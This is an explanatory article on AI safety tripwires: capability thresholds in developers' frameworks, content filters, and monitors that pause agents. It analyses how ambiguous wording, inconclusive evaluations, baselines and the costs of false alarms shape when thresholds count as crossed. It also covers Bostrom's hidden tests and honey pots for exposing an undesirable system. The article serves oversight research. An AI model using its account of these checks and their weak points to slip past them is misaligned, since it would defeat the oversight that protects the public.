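# Safety tripwires whose triggering conditions rest on contested judgments

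## What a safety tripwire is and where judgment enters

A safety tripwire is a rule, set in advance, that stops an activity, restricts it, or holds it for an authorized person's decision when a stated condition is met. Engineers have long used such rules. A nuclear reactor, for example, shuts itself down when a sensor reading passes a set limit, without anyone on shift having to make a judgment. AI developers now use similar rules to decide whether to release a model, whether a chatbot may finish an answer, and whether a software agent may continue its task. But many of these rules depend on conditions that no sensor measures. Informed people acting in good faith can disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, or whether an angry message amounts to a threat.

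A tripwire has four parts. The trigger condition is the "if" clause, as written. The evidence is whatever people or programs consult to learn whether the condition holds, such as test scores, a transcript or an expert's opinion. The decision is a yes-or-no finding, based on that evidence, by a particular person, committee or program. The response is the "then" clause: what must stop, what protection the developer must add, or who must look at the case next. In the reactor the first three parts are nearly a single step, since the condition is a number, the evidence is a reading, and the decision is a comparison of the two. In AI they are separate, and each requires somebody's judgment.

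Some tripwires end in an automatic halt, where a yes at the decision step triggers the response without further deliberation. Others are escalation rules, under which a yes only passes the case to someone with more authority or information. With an automatic halt, people make their judgments in advance, when they choose the wording or the number. An escalation rule leaves some of the judgment until a case arises, but this causes delay and requires someone competent to review the case.

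Three kinds of AI tripwire matter here. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards or a halt are needed. A content filter uses a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, and blocks or interrupts any text that scores above a cut-off. A monitor watches an AI agent (a model that takes actions such as running code or sending messages) and can pause it or alert a person. Real systems combine halts with escalation. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described classifiers that score an answer while the model is still writing it, a slower layer in which a model that is cheap to run passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, and human reviewers for edge cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the company's internal use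 of its models, between monitoring after the fact and interventions that block an action.

Capability thresholds mostly appear in safety frameworks, the documents developers publish to set out their thresholds and responses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that had a framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting a model's development. Reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

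### From Bostrom's tripwires to if-then commitments

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes tripwires as one of several ways to control what such a machine can do. They are mechanisms that "automatically detect and react to various kinds of containment failure". According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, developers run tests hidden from the system and switch it off if a test finds it past a set limit, which might concern its behaviour, ability or content. They might also set up a "honey pot", an opening that would tempt an undesirable system into revealing itself.

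The present form of tripwire came out of attempts to give companies something they could sign. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, dates the first formulation to early 2023 at METR, where he is policy director. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, described the general scheme in a Carnegie Endowment primer in September 2024. He called it "if-then commitments", a name he credits to another paper. If a model has capability X, the "tripwire capability", the developer must have protections Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. This is milder than Bostrom's tripwire, which ends in a shutdown, because the developer stops only if its protections are not ready.

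In his worked example, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor, interactively, to the point where the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

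Even though Karnofsky set out to write a clear example, he needed footnotes to explain two of his terms and left a third undefined for the time being. In the notes, the actor has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" is, for instance, anything above 10 percent. He did not define "catastrophically damaging," but offered the Covid-19 pandemic as one reference point. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) said he had looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

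The evidence is harder still. The ideal experiment would tell two groups of reasonably talented amateurs to make and release the weapon using basic equipment, one with the model and one without, and compare their success. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use easier tests, such as a laboratory task with a harmless substitute or a set of biology questions, and somebody then has to argue what the results imply about the real task.

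Karnofsky and Painter both stress that if-then commitments are politically attractive. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think they are decades off can sign the same commitment, because the sceptics expect never to have to act on it. But signing only postpones their disagreement, and they will later argue about whether the condition has been met.

### Why people disagree about whether the condition holds

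Vague wording is one cause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall, or doubling the productivity of researchers. One can happen without the other. Suppose a careful study found that AI had doubled what each researcher gets done, but models were improving only a third faster than before because computing power had become the bottleneck. Two people could accept every number in that study and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met, and a larger study would not settle it. In April 2026, Anthropic amended the text to make clear that it meant the first reading. A different question about what it takes to meet the threshold arose in November. *Derived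 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected future models, a day after judging that its newest released model had not met it.

This kind of vagueness can remain in a document for years without causing harm. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that a model that fails easy tests is far from the tripwire under almost any reading of it. The wording starts to matter once models pass the easy tests, because whoever designs a harder one must choose a reading.

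The evidence may also be inconclusive, even where everyone agrees on what the tripwire's wording means. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, which ruled out a strong argument for low risk, but passing them fell well short of showing that an amateur with the model could build such a weapon. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, especially because stronger models were available by the time it finished.

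In principle, more testing is the right remedy here. If the trial had shown that amateurs with the model succeeded far more often than amateurs without it, people on both sides would have had to change their views. So far, though, it has proved difficult to run such trials faster than developers release models. Karnofsky also warns in his Carnegie Endowment primer that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, since better prompting or later training may bring out abilities they missed.

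People who agree on the wording and the evidence can still disagree because they weigh the possible harms differently, as they did over pausing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined the company and led the rewrite, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the harms of pausing alone would outweigh the benefits, because some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and, while the evidence remained ambiguous, most onlookers would see it as a false alarm. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, accepted much of this and reached a fairly positive view of the new policy. They still saw two drawbacks to dropping the commitment, which were that Anthropic is more likely to deploy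 a model with unacceptable risks and that the world loses the credible signal a real pause would have sent.

No biology test bears on that exchange. Part of it is factual, such as what rivals would do, but those facts concern companies and governments, so another evaluation of the model won't supply them. The rest is about how bad an unnecessary pause is compared with a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented. Karnofsky had already conceded in the 2024 sketch that judgments about likelihood and risk tolerance would inevitably play a large role.

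It is difficult to confine this weighing to the response and keep the finding purely factual when the trigger condition contains a word like "substantial" or "unacceptable". The people making the finding may also feel pressure to avoid the response. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or pause, and Karnofsky recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but the pressure he felt came from the consequences of the response, not from the test results.

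### The cost of firing and the cost of staying silent

A tripwire can fire when it should not (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it should (a miss). Unless the evidence improves, almost any change that makes one of these errors rarer makes the other more common, so whoever sets the tripwire has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to have fewer misses.

Elementary decision theory gives a rule for this. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right choice would have cost. If the tripwire fires, it is a mistake only when the danger is not real, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

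(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Say a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19, in whatever unit. The tripwire should then fire whenever p exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent. At exactly 5 percent both choices have an expected cost of 0.95. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody needs to put a dollar figure on a catastrophe, though they do need to say how many false alarms they would put up with to avoid one. (This p is not the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example. His figure belongs to the trigger condition and describes the attacker's chance of success with the model's help; p is the chance that the model meets the condition at all.)

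Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same evidence and agree that p is 10 percent. Ana thinks a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, while Ben thinks it is four times as bad, perhaps because he expects other defences to catch most attackers.

| | C_false | C_miss | Fire when p exceeds | Expected cost of firing at p = 10% | Expected cost of silence at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
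| Ben | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Ana triggers the tripwire and Ben doesn't, and neither has made an error. Further testing could bring them to the same decision by moving p below 5 percent or above 20 percent. As long as p stays between those thresholds, they will keep disagreeing however precisely they measure it.

The rule also helps explain Anthropic's change of course, though the company did not put it this way. In 2025 the response was a set of safeguards that Anthropic later said it could implement at reasonable cost. When a false alarm does little harm, a modest probability of danger justifies firing the tripwire, and Anthropic fired it without waiting for proof. At the higher thresholds, the response was a possible pause, perhaps for years. If C_false rises from 1 to 19 in the example while C_miss stays at 19, the probability needed to justify firing rises from 5 percent to 50 percent.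 Evidence that easily justified the safeguards would therefore fall far short of justifying the pause.

A false alarm from a content filter usually does much less harm, such as refusing to answer a chemistry student's question. But the developer sets one cut-off for all later messages, and that cut-off determines how many such students the filter will turn away for each dangerous answer it stops.

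A third option is to escalate the case to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer can always find out the truth, at a cost of 0.2 per case. With Ana's costs, review has a lower expected cost than silence once p exceeds about 1 percent, and than firing outright until p reaches 80 percent. This wide range explains why designers turn to human review whenever a condition is hard to judge. But the calculation overstates the value of review, because it assumes that the reviewer is never wrong and that the danger can wait for the answer. If the reviewer has no better evidence than the person who escalated the case, review adds the 0.2 cost and a delay without improving the decision.

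## How capability thresholds are worded

A threshold for misuse has to specify whom the model helps, how much it helps them, what to compare that help with, and how much harm could follow. Developers seldom specify all four in numbers. They instead use words such as "significantly" and "sufficient", each of which leaves a decision to whoever later applies the threshold. The wording can also matter in law, because developers largely set the standard they must meet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for missing a standard common to all developers.

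### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has one threshold for known kinds of weapon and another for novel ones. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to deploy it. Only the actor is reasonably clear, because Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background. The threshold doesn't specify how much help is significant, or what to compare it with. A student with a model might do far better than a student working alone but barely better than one with a search engine. "Serious potential" and "catastrophic" also require judgments about likelihood and scale. Karnofsky's 2024 example,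 though only an illustration, included a budget, a deadline and a 10 percent chance of success.

Anthropic took more trouble over novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic restates this as a question about a team: could a well-resourced group, using the model, take a new agent all the way from design to release, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists? Four footnotes narrow the terms:

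- The weapons in question could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.
- The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists is, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

These footnotes rule out reading "a small number" as five people, or assuming that the team has the budget of a superpower. But no footnote defines "functionally substitute", the phrase on which the threshold mostly depends. Suppose a team has a 60 percent chance of success with the specialist and 40 percent with the model. Or suppose the model can do nearly everything the specialist does, but the team gets stuck on the remaining step. In either case, two biologists who accept every footnote could still disagree about whether the model had substituted for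 the specialist.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel weapons and introduced the substitution test, which asks whether a team still needs to hire someone. Anthropic said the new text would better track the threat it was worried about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agrees that scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new text covers only that path. A model that let an existing specialist finish in a month what used to take years might not meet the condition, because it would replace nobody. The new test is more definite than asking whether a team gets "substantial" help, but it covers fewer of the ways a model could be dangerous.

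### Cyberattacks

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy described the danger but said the right threshold was not yet clear, and version 3.0 dropped the category. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do have such thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of the two.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls its thresholds critical capability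 levels, and a model meets the cyberattack threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it must be able to do | Compared with | Scale of harm | Words left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Help make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Not stated | "Catastrophic" | "significantly", "serious potential", "catastrophic" |
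| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Stand in for a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse | "functionally substitute", "well-resourced", "world-leading" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Automate attacks, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Not stated | Not stated | "bottlenecks", "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody: the model acts alone | Build exploits, or plan and execute novel attacks | Not stated | Not stated | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel", "high-level" |
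| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Give uplift with attacks | A world without generative AI | "Severe" | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe" |

OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by what would happen as a result. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same harm, but they note that a model could reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level. For example, a model that can break into the networks of mid-sized companies may add little harm if it is released while those companies are using it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

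A capability is usually easier to test than the harm it could cause. Evaluators can build a practice network, have the model attack it and check the log for human intervention. They still have to decide how well defended the network must be to count as "reasonably hardened". To apply Google DeepMind's wording, they would also need to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

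### Compared with what?

Whether a model gives significant help depends heavily on what the attacker could do without it. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world that has no generative AI, while Anthropic's footnote on novel weapons uses a world with only 2023's models as the baseline. Both baselines stay fixed as the technology improves. The alternative is to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose.

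A moving baseline can miss small increases in risk that add up. Suppose a group using the best models of 2023 has a 1 percent chance of producing a weapon, and each new model raises that chance by one percentage point over the best model already available. A developer that considers any increase under three points insignificant will approve every release, though after nine releases the group's chance is 10 percent. Measured against a fixed 2023 baseline, the third release would reach the three-point threshold.

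There is a serious case for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that is just as helpful to an attacker, withholding a new one protects very few people, but a tripwire with a fixed baseline would still fire. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI also makes its risk assessment depend partly on what other developers do.

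Anthropic keeps marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what others already pose, out of its weapons thresholds but allows it as a reason for going ahead once the risk is known. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors' models and safeguards, an account of the benefits of continuing, and the steps it took to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the risk report, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve it.

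These requirements make a marginal argument harder to use, but they don't determine when it is sound. Anthropic defines the argument in terms of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, which are unavoidable from the point of view of one company deciding alone. If four companies each count the risks from the other three as unavoidable, each can correctly report that stopping alone would change little, even though all four stopping would change a great deal.

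### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and most of the difficulty has been in defining "faster". A developer's models can now meet the threshold in either of two ways.

One criterion is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would count. Even with this numerical limit, someone has to decide which expenses go into each total and whether a model that does 95 percent of the work has "fully" substituted for anyone. Because the researchers would still be at work, Anthropic would also have to estimate what would happen without them.

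The other is acceleration, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain, or effective scale-up, of 3 × 3 = 9. A second such year brings the total to 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not an 18-fold one, which would equal only about 1.3 years of progress at the old pace.

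If compute still only triples in that year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates roughly two to three times the usual pace, and uses this to calculate the increase in research labour needed. New algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the labour speeds up, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is therefore four to nine times, and she raises it to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls the figure very uncertain.

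Her estimate suggests how far apart the two readings of version 3.0's "compress two years" sentence were. AI would have to make researchers twice as fast under the productivity reading, but perhaps ten times as fast under the doubled-progress reading that Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1. Anthropic called the update minor, and it may have been if the company had always meant doubled progress. But for anyone who had read the sentence as being about productivity, the update made the threshold much higher.

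The July revision addressed the case where AI keeps progress from slowing but doesn't visibly speed it up. Suppose progress has been running at nine-fold a year, and a shortage of chips would have cut it to three-fold if AI tools hadn't kept it at nine. A nine-fold increase is two three-fold increases in a row, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might be continuing rather than accelerating. Under version 3.4, progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. The example meets the first condition but not the second. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development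 of their successors, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Even after these rewordings, the threshold depends on several judgments. One is the rate of progress to expect without AI, which nobody can observe. Another is when AI's contribution became "significant", because only progress from before then can serve as the historical baseline. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If that's right, the faster pace of 2025 belongs in the baseline and the threshold is harder to reach. For example, if the earlier pace was nine-fold a year and the 2025 pace fifteen-fold, the required scale-up is 225-fold with 2025 in the baseline and 81-fold without it. A disagreement about what caused the 2025 speed-up can therefore determine whether the threshold is found to have been met.

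Anthropic must also find it "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automation, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity. People can call something plausible while thinking it is probably false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, although, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. "Plausible" therefore makes the tripwire fairly sensitive, and replacing the word with "probable" could keep the tripwire from triggering on the same evidence. The choice of word matters because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

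Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, so the finding requires a forecast as well as an explanation of the past. Because the condition uses the word "expect", a developer can also forecast the doubling itself. Zinner points out that benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a developer that waited to observe a doubling might act too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if the developer publishes its basis. When Anthropic relied on expected progress in November, it did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

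### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers have long argued about the same choice. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, both for people who must guess what they require and for those who decide cases. A detailed rule is worth writing if the same situation will come up many times, because lawmakers only have to work it out once.

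By Kaplow's reasoning, a filter that checks millions of messages needs detailed rules, while a threshold that a company applies to a few models a year can remain a standard. In Kaplow's driving example, however, independent courts apply the standard to drivers. A developer that interprets "significantly" for its own model, with a release waiting, has the same flexibility but no independent judge.

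Anthropic's first policy had more rules than its current one. It required tests every three months, with a safety margin equal to a six-fold increase in effective compute. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and could not make confident predictions about the margin. It also found that testing every three months took time teams could have spent improving the tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months and replaced tests named in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or be triggered well before a model reached the level of real concern.

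Those are real drawbacks, and a company can't avoid them just by choosing its numbers more carefully, since the best test keeps changing. But anyone could establish from the dates that the tests were three days late, and there is no comparable way to establish how far an argument falls short of being "strong", the standard in version 3.4's recommendations to the industry. Anthropic acknowledges there that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

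Mowshowitz doubts that precise wording would bind developers. He expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous-seeming model as having crossed even if it technically fell short. He would still like them to honour thresholds that seem wrong in a particular case, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why crossing one shouldn't count. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants them to need much stronger grounds for doing so, especially when a pending release prompts the change.

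### Turning a threshold into a number

Anterola and colleagues try to make the companies' thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm, and they carry the translation furthest for cyberattacks. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the probability of success (P) and the damage per success (h). They do this with and without AI, and take the difference:

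added harm = (N with AI × P with AI × h) − (N without AI × P without AI × h)

In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, it adds $40 million, for a total of $60 million. The researchers then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If restricted access cuts attackers' use of the model to a tenth of what it would be with public access, the added harm falls to $4 million.

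The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that estimate, full public access to a model able to carry out a complete network intrusion would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The threshold used for comparison is $1 billion, a figure that SB 53 uses to define catastrophic damage. To keep the added harm below it, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of public access. At the bottom of the range for cybercrime costs, full public access would still add about $13 billion of harm a year, so the conclusion about public access doesn't depend on the exact starting figure.

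The figure also depends on the success rates, attack volumes and effects of restricted access, which the researchers chose themselves and present as illustrations to replace with better data. They also warn that SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, whereas their figure is a total for a whole year.

Partly for these reasons, they base their proposed tripwire on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network rather than on the dollar figures. A model should trigger stronger safeguards, they propose, if the rate at which it completes all 32 steps is distinguishable from zero. Auditors would fix the test software and the number of attempts beforehand, and allow 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. The wording has to include the token limit because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens, with no sign of levelling off. No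 model before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that April, completed it in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in three of ten according to an April report and six of ten in a more recent evaluation.

Anterola and colleagues prefer this yes-or-no condition to a cut-off such as 5 percent, because a developer could always dispute the choice of 5. To stop a single lucky run from triggering the tripwire, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. This safeguard doesn't work, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent, which is enough to trigger the tripwire.

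The proposed rule amounts to "at least one success", so the chance of triggering it depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. If the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 1 percent, one success in ten attempts would no longer trigger the rule, but two would, because the lower end would be about 2.5 percent. Someone would then have to defend the choice of 1 percent, which is the kind of argument the researchers hoped to avoid.

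The public evidence on biological weapons was judged too thin to support a comparable number. For automated research, the proposal is to set expected harm aside and instead measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. An auditor would still have to choose the baseline.

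## How test results become a finding that a threshold is crossed

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so developers reach a finding in steps. They begin with a threat scenario, such as a few people with little money using a chatbot to try to make a known virus. Next they choose a measurable proxy for the scenario, such as a set of questions about laboratory problems, and score the model's answers. Experts judge what the score implies about the scenario. Based on their judgment, someone with authority finds that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the developer can't rule it out.

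Much of the disagreement arises when experts interpret the results. Suppose a model outscores most virologists on the test questions. Experts wrote those questions in technical language, but the people in the scenario may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Even if they know exactly what to do, they may still contaminate their cells. A biologist who thinks most amateurs fail because of poor lab technique will find the score mildly worrying, while one who thinks they mainly lack good advice will find it alarming. In February 2026, Anthropic said its best model had high levels of biological knowledge but still rated the danger from novel weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

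### Why failing is more informative than passing

Anyone who can guide an amateur through making a virus can surely answer basic questions about viruses. If that also holds for models, a model that fails those questions can't provide such guidance, and the developer can conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Passing doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because a model may have textbook knowledge and still be unable to help someone with laboratory work.

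An invented example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models really could guide an amateur, and that 99 of those pass the test, along with 630 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 99 | 630 | 13.6% |
| Fail | 1 | 270 | 0.4% |

If 900 of 1,000 models are harmless, an untested model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Failing a capability test cuts that chance to almost nothing, while passing raises it by less than four percentage points. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass. Once 855 of the 900 do, a pass leaves the chance at about 10 percent, and hardly any model fails.

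This is roughly the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in early 2026. It wrote that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Some models would fail again if the test were harder, but failing rules out danger only if every dangerous model would pass. If evaluators test for skills that the scenario doesn't require, some dangerous models will fail too. The designers of a harder test therefore need to know which skills an attacker needs, and biologists disagree about that.

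### Elicitation and safety margins

A model can also fail because the testers used it badly. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, through better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or further training. If poor elicitation made 20 of the 100 dangerous models fail instead of one, a failing model would have a 7 percent chance of being dangerous rather than 0.4 percent. Testers can elicit poorly without meaning to.

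Ordinary users leave a good deal of a model's ability unused. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

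It is unclear how skilled a user a test should assume. If the scenario involves amateurs who prompt poorly, a test with expert prompting will overstate what they could do today. But amateurs improve with practice, and one skilled user can publish prompts for everyone else. A developer that wants a rule-out finding to hold for as long as a model is available therefore has reason to test with better elicitation than the average attacker would manage.

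A finding that a model is below the threshold also has to hold until the next round of tests. Developers can allow for this by setting an early-warning level below the dangerous one. Suppose the danger begins when a model can finish tasks that take a specialist 40 hours, the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, and the next tests are six months away. In six months the length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so models that can finish 14-hour tasks now could have successors that can finish 40-hour ones by then. The early-warning level would therefore be about 14 hours, or about 9 if better elicitation might add another 50 percent.

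Each of those inputs is an uncertain estimate, as Anthropic found with the six-fold compute margin in its first policy. A wider margin causes more false alarms.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

A more direct test is to put novices in a real laboratory. Most studies of this kind have been short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 76 people could use only the internet. In the other, 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

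The participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The tasks used a harmless virus and stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. To meet the main measure of success, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

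| | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | 95 percent interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells only | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Not given (P = 0.059) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted afterwards because so few people finished. The model gives a probability of about 86 percent that AI helped at all. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

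A developer could use these results to support either of two findings. It could conclude that the best models of mid-2025 had not crossed a threshold for "significant" help, because they gave novices no detectable help in completing the workflow. Or it could conclude that significant help had not been ruled out, because the intervals are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate. A ratio of 2.62 would raise it from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. The trial is reassuring if help counts as significant only when it triples the success rate, but largely inconclusive if a 50 percent increase would be worrying.

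The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

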